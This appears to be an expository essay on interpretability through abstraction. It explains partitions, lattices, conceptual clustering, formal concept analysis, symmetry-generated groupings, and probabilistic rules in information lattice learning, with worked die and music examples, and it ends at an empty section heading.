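# Interpretability through abstraction: how grouping data into clusters or equivalence classes yields concepts and rules

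## Partitions and equivalence relations as a model of abstraction

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make learned models and their results understandable to people. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* uses the word for methods that help people understand why a model produced a given output. This is difficult because engineers write the rules of training, but the resulting behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that no person can read. Besides correct answers, an interpretable system would have to provide an account of what it has learned, in terms that a particular audience can follow and check. Researchers have no agreed formal test for this, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

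One family of proposals divides all the possible data into groups, ignores the differences inside each group, and reports what the system has learned as facts about the groups. The fullest version is information lattice learning, which Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023), in *Information Lattice Learning*, applied to musical scores, molecules and images of digits. Their question is "what makes X an X", which accurate classification may not answer. A program that always tells concertos from other music may teach a listener nothing about what makes a piece a concerto.

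The proposal builds on the old idea that to abstract is to treat different things as the same. A zoologist who calls a dog and a bat mammals ignores nearly all their differences, and a musician who hears C–E–G and F–A–C as major triads ignores which notes were played. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) formalizes this idea with standard, fairly simple definitions. The six faces of a die can illustrate all of them.

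### Equivalence relations, partitions and quotients

Write x ~ y for "x counts as the same as y". The relation ~ is an equivalence relation if it meets three conditions for all elements of the set:

- it is reflexive: x ~ x;
- it is symmetric: if x ~ y, then y ~ x;
- it is transitive: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

Relating two faces of a die when both are odd or both are even meets all three conditions. The relation "differs by at most one from" is not transitive, because it relates 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but not 1 to 3. Everyday resemblance often fails in the same way, since a chain of small differences can connect two things that nobody would confuse.

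A partition of a set is a division of it into non-empty groups such that every element is in exactly one group. Each group is a cell. Three partitions of the die, all taken from *Information Lattice Learning*, will do for the examples:

- odd/even: {1,3,5} and {2,4,6};
- small/large: {1,2,3,4} and {5,6};
- pairs: {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}.

Every equivalence relation determines exactly one partition, and vice versa. Given an equivalence relation, the equivalence class of an element x, written [x], is the set of everything that counts as the same as x. Reflexivity puts x in [x], so no class is empty and every element has a class. If [x] and [y] share an element z, then x ~ z and y ~ z, so x ~ y by symmetry and transitivity, and [x] and [y] are the same class. Different classes therefore have no elements in common, and the classes form a partition. Conversely, given a partition, let x ~ y mean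 that x and y are in the same cell. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and its equivalence classes are the cells of the partition.

The quotient is the set of cells. Grouping the six faces of a die into odd and even gives a quotient with two elements. A map takes each face to its cell, so 3 goes to "odd" and 4 to "even". Yu and Varshney (2026), in *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, call the output of this map a quotient variable. It records the cell of a roll but not the face. The rules in information lattice learning are the probabilities of such a variable's values, such as the probability that a roll is odd.

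### Coarser and finer, join and meet

One partition is coarser than another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells, and the other is then finer. Small/large is coarser than pairs because merging {1,2} with {3,4} produces it. Anyone who knows which pair came up therefore also knows whether the face was small or large. Odd/even is incomparable with both of these partitions, meaning that it is neither coarser nor finer than either one. Merging pairs cannot produce the set of odd faces, and knowing that a face is small does not determine whether it is odd or even. The finest partition puts each face in its own cell, and the coarsest puts all six faces in one cell.

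The join of two partitions is their coarsest common refinement. Its cells are the nonempty intersections of a cell from one partition with a cell from the other. For odd/even and small/large, these are {1,3} (odd and small), {2,4} (even and small), {5} (odd and large) and {6} (even and large). The join represents what a person knows after hearing both announcements. Every pair contains one odd and one even face, so joining odd/even with pairs gives the finest partition, and the two announcements together identify the roll.

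The meet is the finest common coarsening. To find it, we link any two faces that share a cell in either partition, then follow the links as far as they go. With odd/even and small/large, the odd cell links 1, 3 and 5, the large cell links 5 to 6, and the even cell links 6 to 2 and 4. All six faces are connected, so the meet is the single cell {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The meet represents what a person could work out from either announcement alone, which in this case is nothing.

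Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, describe the same two operations in terms of relations. The join relates two elements if both original relations do. The meet contains every link in either relation, plus any others needed to make the result transitive. Many mathematics textbooks reverse the order and swap the two names, so readers have to check which convention a text uses.

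### Why partitions form a lattice

A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a unique join and a unique meet. The partitions of a set, ordered from coarser to finer, form a lattice called the partition lattice. A selection of partitions may not be a lattice, but adding the missing joins and meets makes it one. For the three die partitions, this produces a lattice of six partitions.

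| Partition | Cells | Next coarser among the six |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | odd/even with small/large; pairs |
| Odd/even with small/large | {1,3}, {2,4}, {5}, {6} | odd/even; small/large |
| Pairs | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | small/large |
| Odd/even | {1,3,5}, {2,4,6} | coarsest |
| Small/large | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} | coarsest |
| Coarsest | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | none |

The partition in the second row was not among the original three. Yu and colleagues remark that completing a lattice can reveal abstractions nobody had considered, and that these might be new knowledge. The new partition of the die is a modest discovery, but finding new knowledge this way is more plausible in a large space of chords or molecules. A new partition becomes knowledge only if the data follow some pattern on it.

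People are more used to classifying with trees. Biological taxonomy runs from species through genus and family up to kingdom, with each level merging groups from the one below, and the common methods of hierarchical clustering build the same kind of structure. In a tree, any two groups are either nested or completely separate, which is too restrictive for most collections of things. For example, we might sort a set of red and blue polygons by colour, number of sides and convexity (whether the outline has no dents). The red polygons and the triangles overlap, but neither group contains the other, so no tree can include both. The four-sided polygons and the convex polygons conflict in the same way, because a square belongs to both groups, a dented four-sided figure only to the first, and a triangle only to the second.

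A tree has to split the shapes by one attribute first. If it splits by colour, the triangles are divided between two branches, and no single group contains them all. A lattice includes the partition by colour, the partition by number of sides, and their join, which is the partition by both. Classifying animals raises the same problem, because bats belong with dogs as mammals and with eagles as flying animals.

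### Shannon's lattice of information

The formal idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948 with entropy, H, a measure of the quantity of information. In a short 1953 note, which Hunt and colleagues quote, he wrote that H "can hardly be said to represent the actual information", since two quite different sources can have the same entropy. If the die is fair, for example, learning whether the face is odd or even gives one bit of information, and so does learning whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. These are different pieces of information, because knowing one does not determine the other.

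Shannon identified a piece of information with whatever stays constant when it is translated from one code into another, and called this an information element. Hunt and colleagues illustrate the idea with two programs that test whether a number is even. One returns 1 or 0, and the other returns "Even" or "Odd". Both convey the same information because they partition the inputs in the same way. Shannon observed that information elements form a lattice, in which the join of two elements is everything they convey together and the meet is what they have in common. For a given set of inputs, the full lattice of information elements has the same structure as the lattice of equivalence relations on that set, which the mathematician Øystein Ore had studied in 1942.

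Few people took notice of Shannon's note. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (2007) suggests that this may be because its ideas were abstruse. Hunt and colleagues found around 150 citations of the note and report that, by another group's count, all but ten of the citing works had meant to cite the famous 1948 paper. The note also left gaps, such as how to compute the meet. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) fills this one with a later definition that follows chains of linked outcomes, much as in the die example above.

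The elements of Shannon's lattice carry probabilities, so two different partitions can be the same element. For example, if a loaded die never shows 2, 4 or 5, then "odd" and "small" always occur together on the remaining faces, 1, 3 and 6. Odd/even and small/large are then the same element in Shannon's lattice, though they remain distinct as partitions of the six faces. In the 2018 paper, Yu and colleagues deliberately separate the grouping from the statistics, so that one lattice of partitions can be built before any data arrive and used for every die, fair or loaded.

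### Three things called "concept"

*Information Lattice Learning* calls any cell of a partition a "concept". By that definition {5,6} is a concept, and so is {1,5,6}, which is a cell of the partition {1,5,6}, {2}, {3,4}. Every non-empty set of faces is a concept, because we can always form a partition by putting any remaining faces in another cell. A group can therefore be a concept in this sense without anyone finding it meaningful.

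A human category is a grouping that people use in thought and speech, such as "bird" or "furniture". People judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, whereas membership in a cell of a partition is all or nothing.

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples and must get the labels right. The 2018 paper by Yu, Mineyev and Varshney gives the example of a classifier that labels every man a woman and every woman a man. Its accuracy is zero, but it produces the same partition as a perfect classifier. The partition doesn't include the names of the classes, although people may well need them to use it.

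These differences matter for claims that a system "learns concepts". Any method that outputs a partition learns concepts by definition if "concept" means a cell of the partition, but if it means a human category, the claim is also about people and needs evidence from them.

### The number of partitions

Mathematicians call the number of partitions of a set with n elements the Bell number B(n). For the die it can be worked out by hand. Consider the cell that contains face 6. Some number k of the other five faces lie outside that cell, and these can be partitioned among themselves in B(k) ways. Counting the ways to choose them, for k from 0 to 5, gives

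B(6) = 1·B(0) + 5·B(1) + 10·B(2) + 10·B(3) + 5·B(4) + 1·B(5) = 1 + 5 + 20 + 50 + 75 + 52 = 203.

A set of twelve elements has 4,213,597 partitions, and the number of partitions grows faster than exponentially with the size of the set. Real data spaces are much larger. One toy example in *Information Lattice Learning* has two players at twelve-key pianos, each sounding one note at a time, which makes 144 possible pairs of notes. There are 2^143 ways, or roughly 10^43, to partition those pairs into at most two cells.

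Such a list is too long for any search, even on a faster computer. Yu and colleagues give two further reasons against using the full lattice. Many of its partitions are nearly identical, differing only in where a few elements fall. And most, like {1,5,6}, {2}, {3,4}, have no criterion that a person could easily grasp, so a rule about them would explain little even if it were true. They therefore search only among partitions generated by a stated feature or symmetry, together with joins and meets of these, so that each partition has a record of how it arose. This method cannot express a regularity, however strong, that none of the available partitions captures, so its results depend heavily on which features and symmetries are used.

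## Where the groups come from: similarity, attributes and symmetry

The most common way to form groups in machine learning is by similarity, which means putting together things that are close to each other. Other methods group things that fit the same description, share an attribute, have the same value under some function, or can be turned into one another by a symmetry. Different methods can divide the same set differently, even a set of only four piano notes.

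The four notes are middle C, the C sharp next to it, and the same two notes an octave higher. The MIDI standard, which electronic instruments use to number pitches, gives middle C the number 60 and adds one for each semitone (the step from one piano key to the next, black or white). An octave is twelve semitones, so the notes are 60, 61, 72 and 73. One reasonable grouping puts neighbours together, as {60,61} and {72,73}. Another puts the Cs together and the C sharps together, as {60,72} and {61,73}.

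### Similarity

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user supplies the data and a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose k starting points as centres.
2. Assign each data point to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are 60 and 61. Note 60 joins the first centre and the other three notes join the second, which moves to their mean, about 68.7. Note 61 is now closer to 60 than to 68.7, so it switches. The centres move to 60.5 and 72.5, no more notes switch, and the algorithm stops at {60,61} and {72,73}. The algorithm always stops because no round can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres. However, some starting centres can lead to a poor grouping.

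No choice of starting centres would put the Cs in one cluster and the C sharps in another. The boundary between two centres lies halfway between them, so each cluster on a line is an unbroken stretch, and any cluster that contains 60 and 72 (both Cs) also contains 61 (a C sharp). The same limit applies in more dimensions, where clusters occupy convex regions (regions without dents or gaps).

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This requires a distance between clusters as well as between points, such as the distance between the two clusters' nearest members. With the four notes, it merges 60 with 61, then 72 with 73, and then the two pairs. This produces a chain of four partitions, each coarser than the one before, and the user chooses which to keep. Four notes have 15 partitions, so the chain misses eleven, including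 the one that separates the Cs from the C sharps. In their 2018 paper on symmetry, Yu and colleagues object to this greedy procedure because it never reverses a merge, which makes an early bad merge hard to recover from.

Both algorithms need a distance and a number of clusters (or a cut-off that fixes the number), and the choice of distance can determine the result. If we ignored octaves when measuring the distance between pitches, every C would be at distance zero from every other C, and agglomerative clustering would merge the Cs first. But whoever chose that distance would already have known the fact that the clustering was meant to find. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no clustering method can meet three simple requirements at once, so there is no ideal method to use instead.

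Both algorithms output only a list of each group's members, perhaps with a centre, so someone has to look through the members to work out what they have in common.

### Groups that must have a description

Conceptual clustering searches for groups and their descriptions together. The system accepts a group only if some description in a chosen language fits it, and it favors groupings with good descriptions. Like k-means, it works without being given the correct classes. Many conceptual clustering systems also determine the number of classes automatically.

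The choice of language strongly affects which groups can be described. Suppose we describe the four notes by name (C or C sharp) and octave (lower or upper), and allow only conjunctions (descriptions joined by "and"). The language can then describe nine groups: each single note, the Cs, the C sharps, the lower notes, the upper notes, and all four together. Eight of the 15 partitions use only these groups. These eight include both of the groupings we started with, but not the partition into {60,73} and {61,72}, because describing {60,73} requires "or" (lower C or upper C sharp).

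Michalski and Stepp (1983), who introduced conceptual clustering, compared it in *Automated Construction of Classifications* with 18 methods of numerical taxonomy, which classify objects by calculated similarity. In both experiments, 14 of the 18 methods gave results that seemed arbitrary and were difficult to interpret. The conceptual clustering results had a simple interpretation and corresponded well to the solutions that people preferred. This is early evidence that requiring a description makes groups more readable. Similarity may sometimes produce readable groups too, since this criticism did not apply to the other four methods.

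The disadvantage is that the system may miss a statistically strong grouping if its description language cannot express it, as the encyclopaedia article *Conceptual clustering* points out. A piece of music that used only notes 60 and 73 would follow a strict rule, but a system restricted to conjunctions, as most implementations are, could not describe those two notes as a group. An exception is COBWEB (1987), whose descriptions are probabilistic, so a cluster's members can share a typical profile without all having the same attributes.

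### Shared attributes

Formal concept analysis, which the mathematician Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, makes the description part of the definition of a concept. It starts from a table of objects and attributes, such as this one:

| | Mammal | Bird | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | × | | |
| Bat | × | | × |
| Eagle | | × | × |
| Penguin | | × | |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects, called its extent, with a set of attributes, called its intent. The extent contains exactly the objects that have every attribute in the intent, and the intent contains exactly the attributes that all objects in the extent share.

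To find a formal concept, we can start from any set of objects, collect the attributes they share, and then collect every object that has all those attributes. Starting from the dog alone, the only attribute is "mammal", and the mammals are the dog and the bat. So {dog} is not an extent, and the search gives the concept of mammals instead. The table has seven formal concepts in all:

| Extent | Intent |
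|---|---|
| Dog, bat, eagle, penguin | (none) |
| Dog, bat | Mammal |
| Eagle, penguin | Bird |
| Bat, eagle | Flies |
| Bat | Mammal, flies |
| Eagle | Bird, flies |
| (none) | Mammal, bird, flies |

One concept is below another if its extent is contained in the other's. This order makes the concepts a lattice, called the concept lattice. Extents shrink and intents grow from the top of the lattice to the bottom.

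These extents overlap, so they don't form a partition. The bat, for example, is in four of them. We could get a partition by grouping objects with identical rows, which is where rough set theory begins, but every row in this table is different, so each animal would be in a group of its own.

In *Information Lattice Learning*, Yu and colleagues claim that partition lattices generalize concept lattices. They argue that any non-empty set can be a cell, so the cells of all the partitions together include every possible extent. This is right except for the empty extent. They also say that any concept lattice is a sublattice of the lattice of all subsets, which is too strong, because a sublattice has to keep the operations of the larger lattice and a concept lattice may not. For example, the smallest subset that contains both the mammals and the flying animals is {dog, bat, eagle}, but the smallest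 extent that contains both is the set of all four animals, because no combination of attributes in the table picks out just those three.

A more important difference is that a cell has no intent. The cell {bat, eagle} is only a set of two animals, with no record that both fly. Information lattice learning makes up for this by tagging each partition with what generated it. The tag "flies or not" and the value "yes" together give the same information as the intent "flies". But the tag is added to the partition, so the lattice of partitions alone contains less information than a concept lattice.

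We can also translate in the other direction. If we give the six faces of a die the attributes "odd", "even", "small" and "large", then every cell of odd/even, of small/large and of their join becomes an extent. Formal concept analysis can therefore represent any partition if someone supplies the attributes. So "generalize" seems to me the wrong word for the relation between the two lattices, unless it refers only to which groups can occur.

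Yu and colleagues have a better argument, which is that a partition must put every element in some cell. Dividing the animals into those that fly and those that don't gives the cell {dog, penguin}, which is not an extent in the table because "does not fly" is not one of the attributes. A partition of animals by species has a cell for each species that nobody has described yet, whereas a concept lattice may leave these out. In music, a partition of all possible chords includes cells for types of chord that have no name. Yu and colleagues consider such cells more interesting for discovery than the known ones.

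### Features

A feature here is any function on the data space. It partitions the space by putting two elements in the same cell if the function has the same value for both. For example, the remainder after division by 12 is 0 for notes 60 and 72, which are both Cs, and 1 for notes 61 and 73, which are both C sharps. This feature divides the whole keyboard into twelve cells, which musicians call pitch classes. Neighbouring notes in a cell are an octave apart, with notes from all the other cells between them, so k-means could not form these cells from the pitch numbers.

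Yu and colleagues build their features from a short list of seed functions, which they apply to vectors of numbers such as chords:

- selecting one or more coordinates, such as the soprano's note;
- sorting the coordinates, or reporting their order from lowest to highest (a function that programmers call argsort);
- taking sums and differences;
- taking the quotient or the remainder after division by each whole number from 2 to 19.

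The system combines these functions by applying one after another. For a chord of two notes, it can take the difference and then the remainder after division by 12. The chords (60,67) and (60,79) have differences of 7 and 19, which both leave a remainder of 7, so they fall in the same cell. That cell contains every chord whose second note is a perfect fifth above the first, ignoring octaves. Elements with equal values before a function is applied still have equal values after it, so each added function can merge cells but not split them, and the partition becomes coarser or stays the same.

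Joins and meets of partitions give further partitions. For example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together determine its remainder after division by 12. A list of remainder functions that stopped at division by 4 could therefore still produce the twelve pitch classes, as the join of the partitions for 3 and 4.

Every partition is "feature-induced", including all 203 partitions of the die, because the function that maps each element to its cell counts as a feature. The restriction therefore comes from the list of seed functions. Yu and colleagues justify their list with Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with some grasp of small numbers, simple arithmetic and geometry. This is a reasonable defence of sorting and subtraction, but a less convincing one of remainders after division by numbers as large as 19. Including all the divisors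 from 2 to 19 does, however, avoid singling out 12 for the sake of music.

### Symmetry

The method in the symmetry paper needs only a set of transformations that we agree to ignore. In the version published in 2023, Yu and colleagues write that, unlike k-means and agglomerative clustering, it needs no data, features or measure of similarity, and it produces a lattice instead of a chain.

For example, we might decide that sliding and turning a polygon makes no difference. Each cell then contains all the polygons congruent to one another. If we also ignore size, the cells become larger and contain all polygons of the same shape.

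The transformations have to form a group. In mathematics, a group of transformations of a set is a collection of one-to-one maps from the set onto itself that includes the map that changes nothing, the reverse of each map in the collection, and the result of performing any two of them in succession. The orbit of an element is everything the group can turn it into. "Being in the same orbit" is an equivalence relation, and each condition on the group secures one of the three properties:

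- the map that changes nothing takes x to itself, so the relation is reflexive;
- if a map takes x to y, its reverse takes y to x, so the relation is symmetric;
- if one map takes x to y and another takes y to z, performing both takes x to z, so the relation is transitive.

The orbits are therefore the cells of a partition.

Chords of three notes show how this produces a musical concept. Write the chord C–E–G as (60,64,67), with one number for each voice. Musicians regard several changes as leaving the type of chord unchanged:

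- an octave shift moves one note up or down by 12;
- a reordering changes which voice has which note;
- a transposition moves all the notes by the same amount.

Transposing (60,64,67) up by 5 gives (65,69,72), which is F–A–C. Moving the second and third notes down an octave gives (65,57,60), and reordering the voices gives (57,60,65), which is A–C–F. All these chords are in one orbit, the set of major triads.

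The minor triad C–E flat–G, or (60,63,67), is in a different orbit. Going up from C to the next C, the major triad has gaps of 4, 3 and 5 semitones, and the minor triad 3, 4 and 5. All three changes preserve the cyclic order of the gaps, and the two orders differ wherever in the cycle we start. Adding inversion as a further symmetry puts both triads in the same orbit. Inversion turns a chord upside down by changing the sign of every number. It takes (60,64,67) to (−60,−64,−67), and transposing this up by 127 gives (67,63,60), which is a C minor triad.

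Each symmetry we add can only enlarge the cell that contains C–E–G, as in this sequence:

| Changes ignored | Cell containing (60,64,67) |
|---|---|
| None | This chord alone |
| Octave shifts | C, E and G in these voices, in any octaves |
| Octave shifts and reordering | All C major triads |
| Octave shifts, reordering and transposition | All major triads |
| All of these and inversion | All major and minor triads |

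These four operations are among the five that the music theorist Dmitri Tymoczko describes. The fifth changes the number of notes by adding a voice that doubles an existing note. Yu and colleagues report that their system recovers the first four but not the fifth, because it is not a transformation in the mathematical sense. It turns a chord of three notes into a chord of four, which belongs to a different space. Musicians nevertheless treat C–E–G and C–E–G–C as the same chord, so not all the ways people count things as the same come from symmetries of a fixed space.

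### What symmetry can and cannot exclude

Yu and colleagues prove three results about the relation between symmetry groups and partitions.

**Different groups can give the same partition.** Take the set {1,2,3,4}. One group repeats the cycle 1→2→3→4→1, and a different group repeats the cycle 1→3→2→4→1. Either group can take any element to any other, so both put all four elements in one cell. So we cannot tell from a partition alone which symmetry produced it. In information lattice learning, a partition may have several tags. For example, "remainder after division by 12" and "unchanged by octave shifts" describe the same partition of the notes. Yu and colleagues compare such tags to different proofs of one theorem, since each may help people understand the partition in a different way.

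**Every partition is the set of orbits of some group.** The proof uses the group generated by all swaps, where a swap exchanges two elements of the same cell and leaves everything else fixed. Any two elements in the same cell are in the same orbit because a swap exchanges them. Elements in different cells are in different orbits because every swap, and therefore every sequence of swaps, keeps each element within its own cell. The orbits are therefore exactly the original cells.

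We can apply this to {1,5,6}, {2}, {3,4}, the partition of a die that seemed to have no sensible criterion. The swaps of 1 with 5, 1 with 6, 5 with 6, and 3 with 4 generate a group of twelve transformations whose orbits are the three cells. This arbitrary partition is therefore as "symmetry-generated" as the major triads, and so is any other partition unless we restrict which symmetries are allowed. The symmetry also doesn't explain this partition, because we had to know the cells to write down the swaps.

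**Joining two groups gives the meet of their partitions.** The join of two groups is the smallest group that contains both. For example, the shifts of the whole numbers by multiples of 4 form one group, and the shifts by multiples of 6 form another. The first group partitions the numbers by their remainder after division by 4, and the second by their remainder after division by 6. The two groups generate a shift by 2 (up 6 and down 4), so the orbits of their join are the even numbers and the odd numbers. This is also the meet of the two partitions, because steps of 4 and 6 connect all the even numbers to each other and all the odd numbers to each other.

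The corresponding statement for intersections fails. The group that changes the sign of a number and the group of all shifts share only the map that changes nothing, which gives the finest partition. But the join of their two partitions pairs each number with its negative, which is coarser.

Yu and colleagues use the result about meets to find the partitions for combinations of transformations. They trace the orbits of one transformation at a time, which is quick, and then compute meets. This avoids testing directly whether some combination takes one element to another, a test that may never finish and that no algorithm can do for every group.

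This can still go wrong when the computation covers only a finite part of an infinite space. For instance, changing both signs takes (1,0) to (−1,0), and adding one to both coordinates then gives (0,1). If the computation includes only points whose coordinates are 0 or 1, it misses the intermediate step and wrongly separates (1,0) from (0,1). Yu and colleagues therefore enlarge the region until the partition of the original part stops changing. In one run on four-dimensional vectors with coordinates between −12 and 12, they computed 31,232 partitions and never needed to enlarge the region by more than one step. The stopping rule is empirical, and they have no general guarantee that it gives the right partition.

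They narrow the set of allowed symmetries in stages, from all transformations to those that preserve distance, and then to those that also map whole-number points to whole-number points. For music, they allow every reordering and sign change of the coordinates, which makes 384 combinations for four-note chords. They combine these only with transpositions, octave shifts, or both. Crystallographers restrict symmetry differently, classifying crystals by 230 symmetry groups of three-dimensional space.

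Yu and colleagues call symmetry a universal prior, meaning an assumption that works in any subject. But they also write that there is no universal way to restrict the symmetries, and that restrictions work best when they suit the subject. I think this limits the claim of universality considerably. The idea of symmetry is general, but a person still has to choose a list of symmetries for music or for crystals, and that choice can bring in knowledge of the subject. A possible alternative is to learn the symmetries. *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Probabilistic Symmetries* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2026) formalizes earlier arguments that learning under a demand for parsimony leads a model to extract them.

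### The two-piano test

*Information Lattice Learning* includes a direct comparison with clustering by similarity. The comparison uses the two twelve-key pianos mentioned earlier, played by Tom and Jerry. Their 144 possible pairs of notes form a square grid, with Tom's key along one side and Jerry's along the other. In the data, Jerry always plays a higher key than Tom, and Tom plays only black keys.

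Yu and colleagues identify six groups in this picture that they consider obvious to people: the region above the diagonal, where Jerry's key is higher, and five columns, one for each black key that Tom can play. They base this on Core Knowledge and on Gestalt theory, which concerns how people see patterns as wholes. They do not report testing it with human participants.

They ran k-means on the raw data and on four transformed versions, one each from principal component analysis (PCA), Isomap, UMAP and an autoencoder. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. Isomap and UMAP rearrange the points while trying to preserve the structure of the data, and an autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs them. For each of the six groups, they found the cluster with the highest Jaccard index, which is the number of elements shared by the group and the cluster,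 divided by the number in at least one of them. A value of 1 means that the two are identical.

| Method | Best match for "Jerry higher" | Best match for any column |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, raw data or PCA | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| k-means, Isomap | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| k-means, UMAP | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| k-means, autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Information lattice learning | 1 | 1 |

Information lattice learning recovered all six groups exactly, but no k-means cluster reached 0.5 for any of them. Much of this failure comes from k-means grouping points by distance. Points at opposite ends of a column are far apart, while points in neighbouring columns can be close together, so k-means tends to cut across the columns.

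The transformed data were also hard to interpret. The first principal component, 0.48 times Jerry's piano key plus 0.87 times Tom's, accounted for 80% of the variance but has no obvious musical meaning. Isomap and UMAP separated the data into five clear clusters, but a person would still have to work out what each one meant.

Yu and colleagues also argue that a single clustering, even a perfect one, would be the wrong kind of answer. Combining the two patterns into one partition would give their join, which is harder to understand than two separate statements, "Jerry plays higher" and "Tom plays black keys". This is a good argument for using several partitions, and it doesn't depend on the scores.

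The seed functions make the scores less impressive. Reporting the order of the two coordinates gives a partition in which "Jerry higher" is a cell, and selecting Tom's coordinate gives one in which every column is a cell. All six groups were in the lattice before the system saw any data, so a Jaccard index of 1 was already possible. The data could add only that these two partitions matter here and that, of Tom's twelve columns, only the black keys are in use.

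k-means had no such help. If we gave it only Tom's coordinate and set k to 5, the best solution would put each black key in its own cluster, with no error at all. The comparison thus shows mainly that order and single coordinates are better than distance for describing this example. Yu and colleagues can fairly reply that their functions are generic and that nobody designed them for Tom and Jerry. But they also designed the example, and both of its patterns happen to be ones that a single seed function can express.

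The test would have been more informative if it had included another method that works with descriptions. Yu and colleagues say their approach is closer to conceptual clustering than to k-means, but they did not include conceptual clustering among the baselines. Formal concept analysis would pass this test easily. If we listed the 144 pairs in a table, with attributes for Tom's key and for which player is higher, all six groups would be extents, each with its intent. But the table would also contain many other extents, and formal concept analysis alone would not identify which of them explain how Tom and Jerry play.

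## Probabilistic rules over a partition

Partitions built from features or symmetries do not depend on the data. We use the data only to assign a probability to each cell. A partition with a probability for every cell is a probabilistic rule, and information lattice learning represents its results as rules of this kind.

### From a distribution to a rule

Let p be a probability distribution over a finite set, with p(x) the probability of element x. The rule r on a partition gives each cell C the total probability of its members:

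r(C) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in C.

This step is projection. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a biased die whose faces, from 1 to 6, have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. An odd roll has probability 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. The three partitions of the die give these rules:

| Partition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Odd/even | {1,3,5}: 0.6; {2,4,6}: 0.4 |
| Small/large | {1,2,3,4}: 0.7; {5,6}: 0.3 |
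| Pairs | {1,2}: 0.3; {3,4}: 0.4; {5,6}: 0.3 |

Small/large is coarser than pairs, so we can get its rule from the rule on pairs by adding 0.3 and 0.4. We can't recover the rule on pairs from the rule on small/large, because 0.7 could be the sum of many different numbers. A distribution has exactly one rule on each partition, so its rules form a lattice of the same shape as the lattice of partitions.

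The formula also works for images. If x is a pixel and p(x) is its darkness, a rule gives the total amount of ink in each region.

Rules are easier to estimate than full distributions because each cell pools the data for its members. In 100 rolls of this die, the share of odd rolls is typically off from 0.6 by about 0.05, or 8% of its value. The share of ones is typically off from 0.1 by 0.03, or 30%. Yu and colleagues report that MUS-ROVER, their system for learning rules of composition from scores, tolerates small amounts of random noise, partly because of how they define rules. Pooling does not correct consistent errors. If a transcriber wrote every bass note an octave too low, the rule about the bass's range would be wrong however many scores we collected.

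### From rules back to a distribution

Lifting is the reverse of projection. It starts from one or more rules and looks for full distributions that satisfy them, of which there are usually infinitely many. "General lifting" means the whole set. "Special lifting" picks the most uniform one, on the principle that we should not treat two outcomes differently without a reason.

With a single rule, special lifting divides each cell's probability equally among its members. If we know only that a die lands odd with probability 0.6, each odd face gets 0.2 and each even face about 0.133. This is a case of Jeffrey's rule, a standard way to update probabilities when new evidence changes the probabilities of the cells but not the proportions within them. *Ergodic Theorems for Dynamic Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2020) states the rule as P\*(A) = Σ P(A | E) P\*(E), summed over the cells E, where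 P is the old distribution (in this example, a fair die) and P\* is the new one.

Two rules are harder to combine. Suppose we know that an odd roll has probability 0.6 and a small roll 0.7, but not the six probabilities behind them. Let t be the probability of {1,3}, the faces that are both odd and small. The two rules then fix the rest of the table:

| | Odd | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | {1,3}: t | {2,4}: 0.7 − t | 0.7 |
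| Large | {5}: 0.6 − t | {6}: t − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so t must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The rules do not narrow t further. To get a single value of t, we need a definition of "most uniform", and there are two standard ones.

**Least squares.** Information lattice learning minimizes the sum of the squared probabilities, because this is easier to compute. One minus this sum is a form of Tsallis entropy, a generalization of Shannon's entropy, and it equals the chance that two independent rolls show different faces. Faces 1 and 3 share t equally, as 2 and 4 share 0.7 − t, so the sum is

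t²/2 + (0.7 − t)²/2 + (0.6 − t)² + (t − 0.3)².

Its derivative is 6t − 2.5, which is zero at t = 5/12, or about 0.417.

**Maximum entropy.** The alternative is to maximize Shannon's entropy, −Σ q(x) log q(x), where q is the reconstructed distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t(t − 0.3) = (0.7 − t)(0.6 − t).

The t² terms cancel, leaving t = 0.42.

The true value is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.40, so both methods come close. The maximum-entropy answer is 0.6 × 0.7, as if parity and size were independent, because exactly half of the small faces and half of the large faces are odd. The answer would not be a product like this if the second partition were {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. If both rules then gave probabilities of one half, maximum entropy would return a fair die, on which {1,3} has probability 1/3 rather than the 1/4 that independence would give.

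Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints*, prove that exactly one maximum-entropy distribution exists whenever the constraints come from some actual distribution. They compute it by iterative proportional fitting, an old method that applies Jeffrey's rule to one partition after another:

1. Start with a fair die, where every face has probability 1/6.
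2. Multiply the odd faces by 1.2 and the even faces by 0.8, so that the odd faces total 0.6. The odd faces now have 0.2 each and the even faces 0.133.
3. The small faces now total 0.667. Multiply them by 1.05 and the large faces by 0.9, so that the small faces total 0.7.

The result is 0.21, 0.14, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12. The odd faces still total 0.6, so the method can stop. In general, each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so the method has to repeat the adjustments many times.

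### How much the choice of method matters

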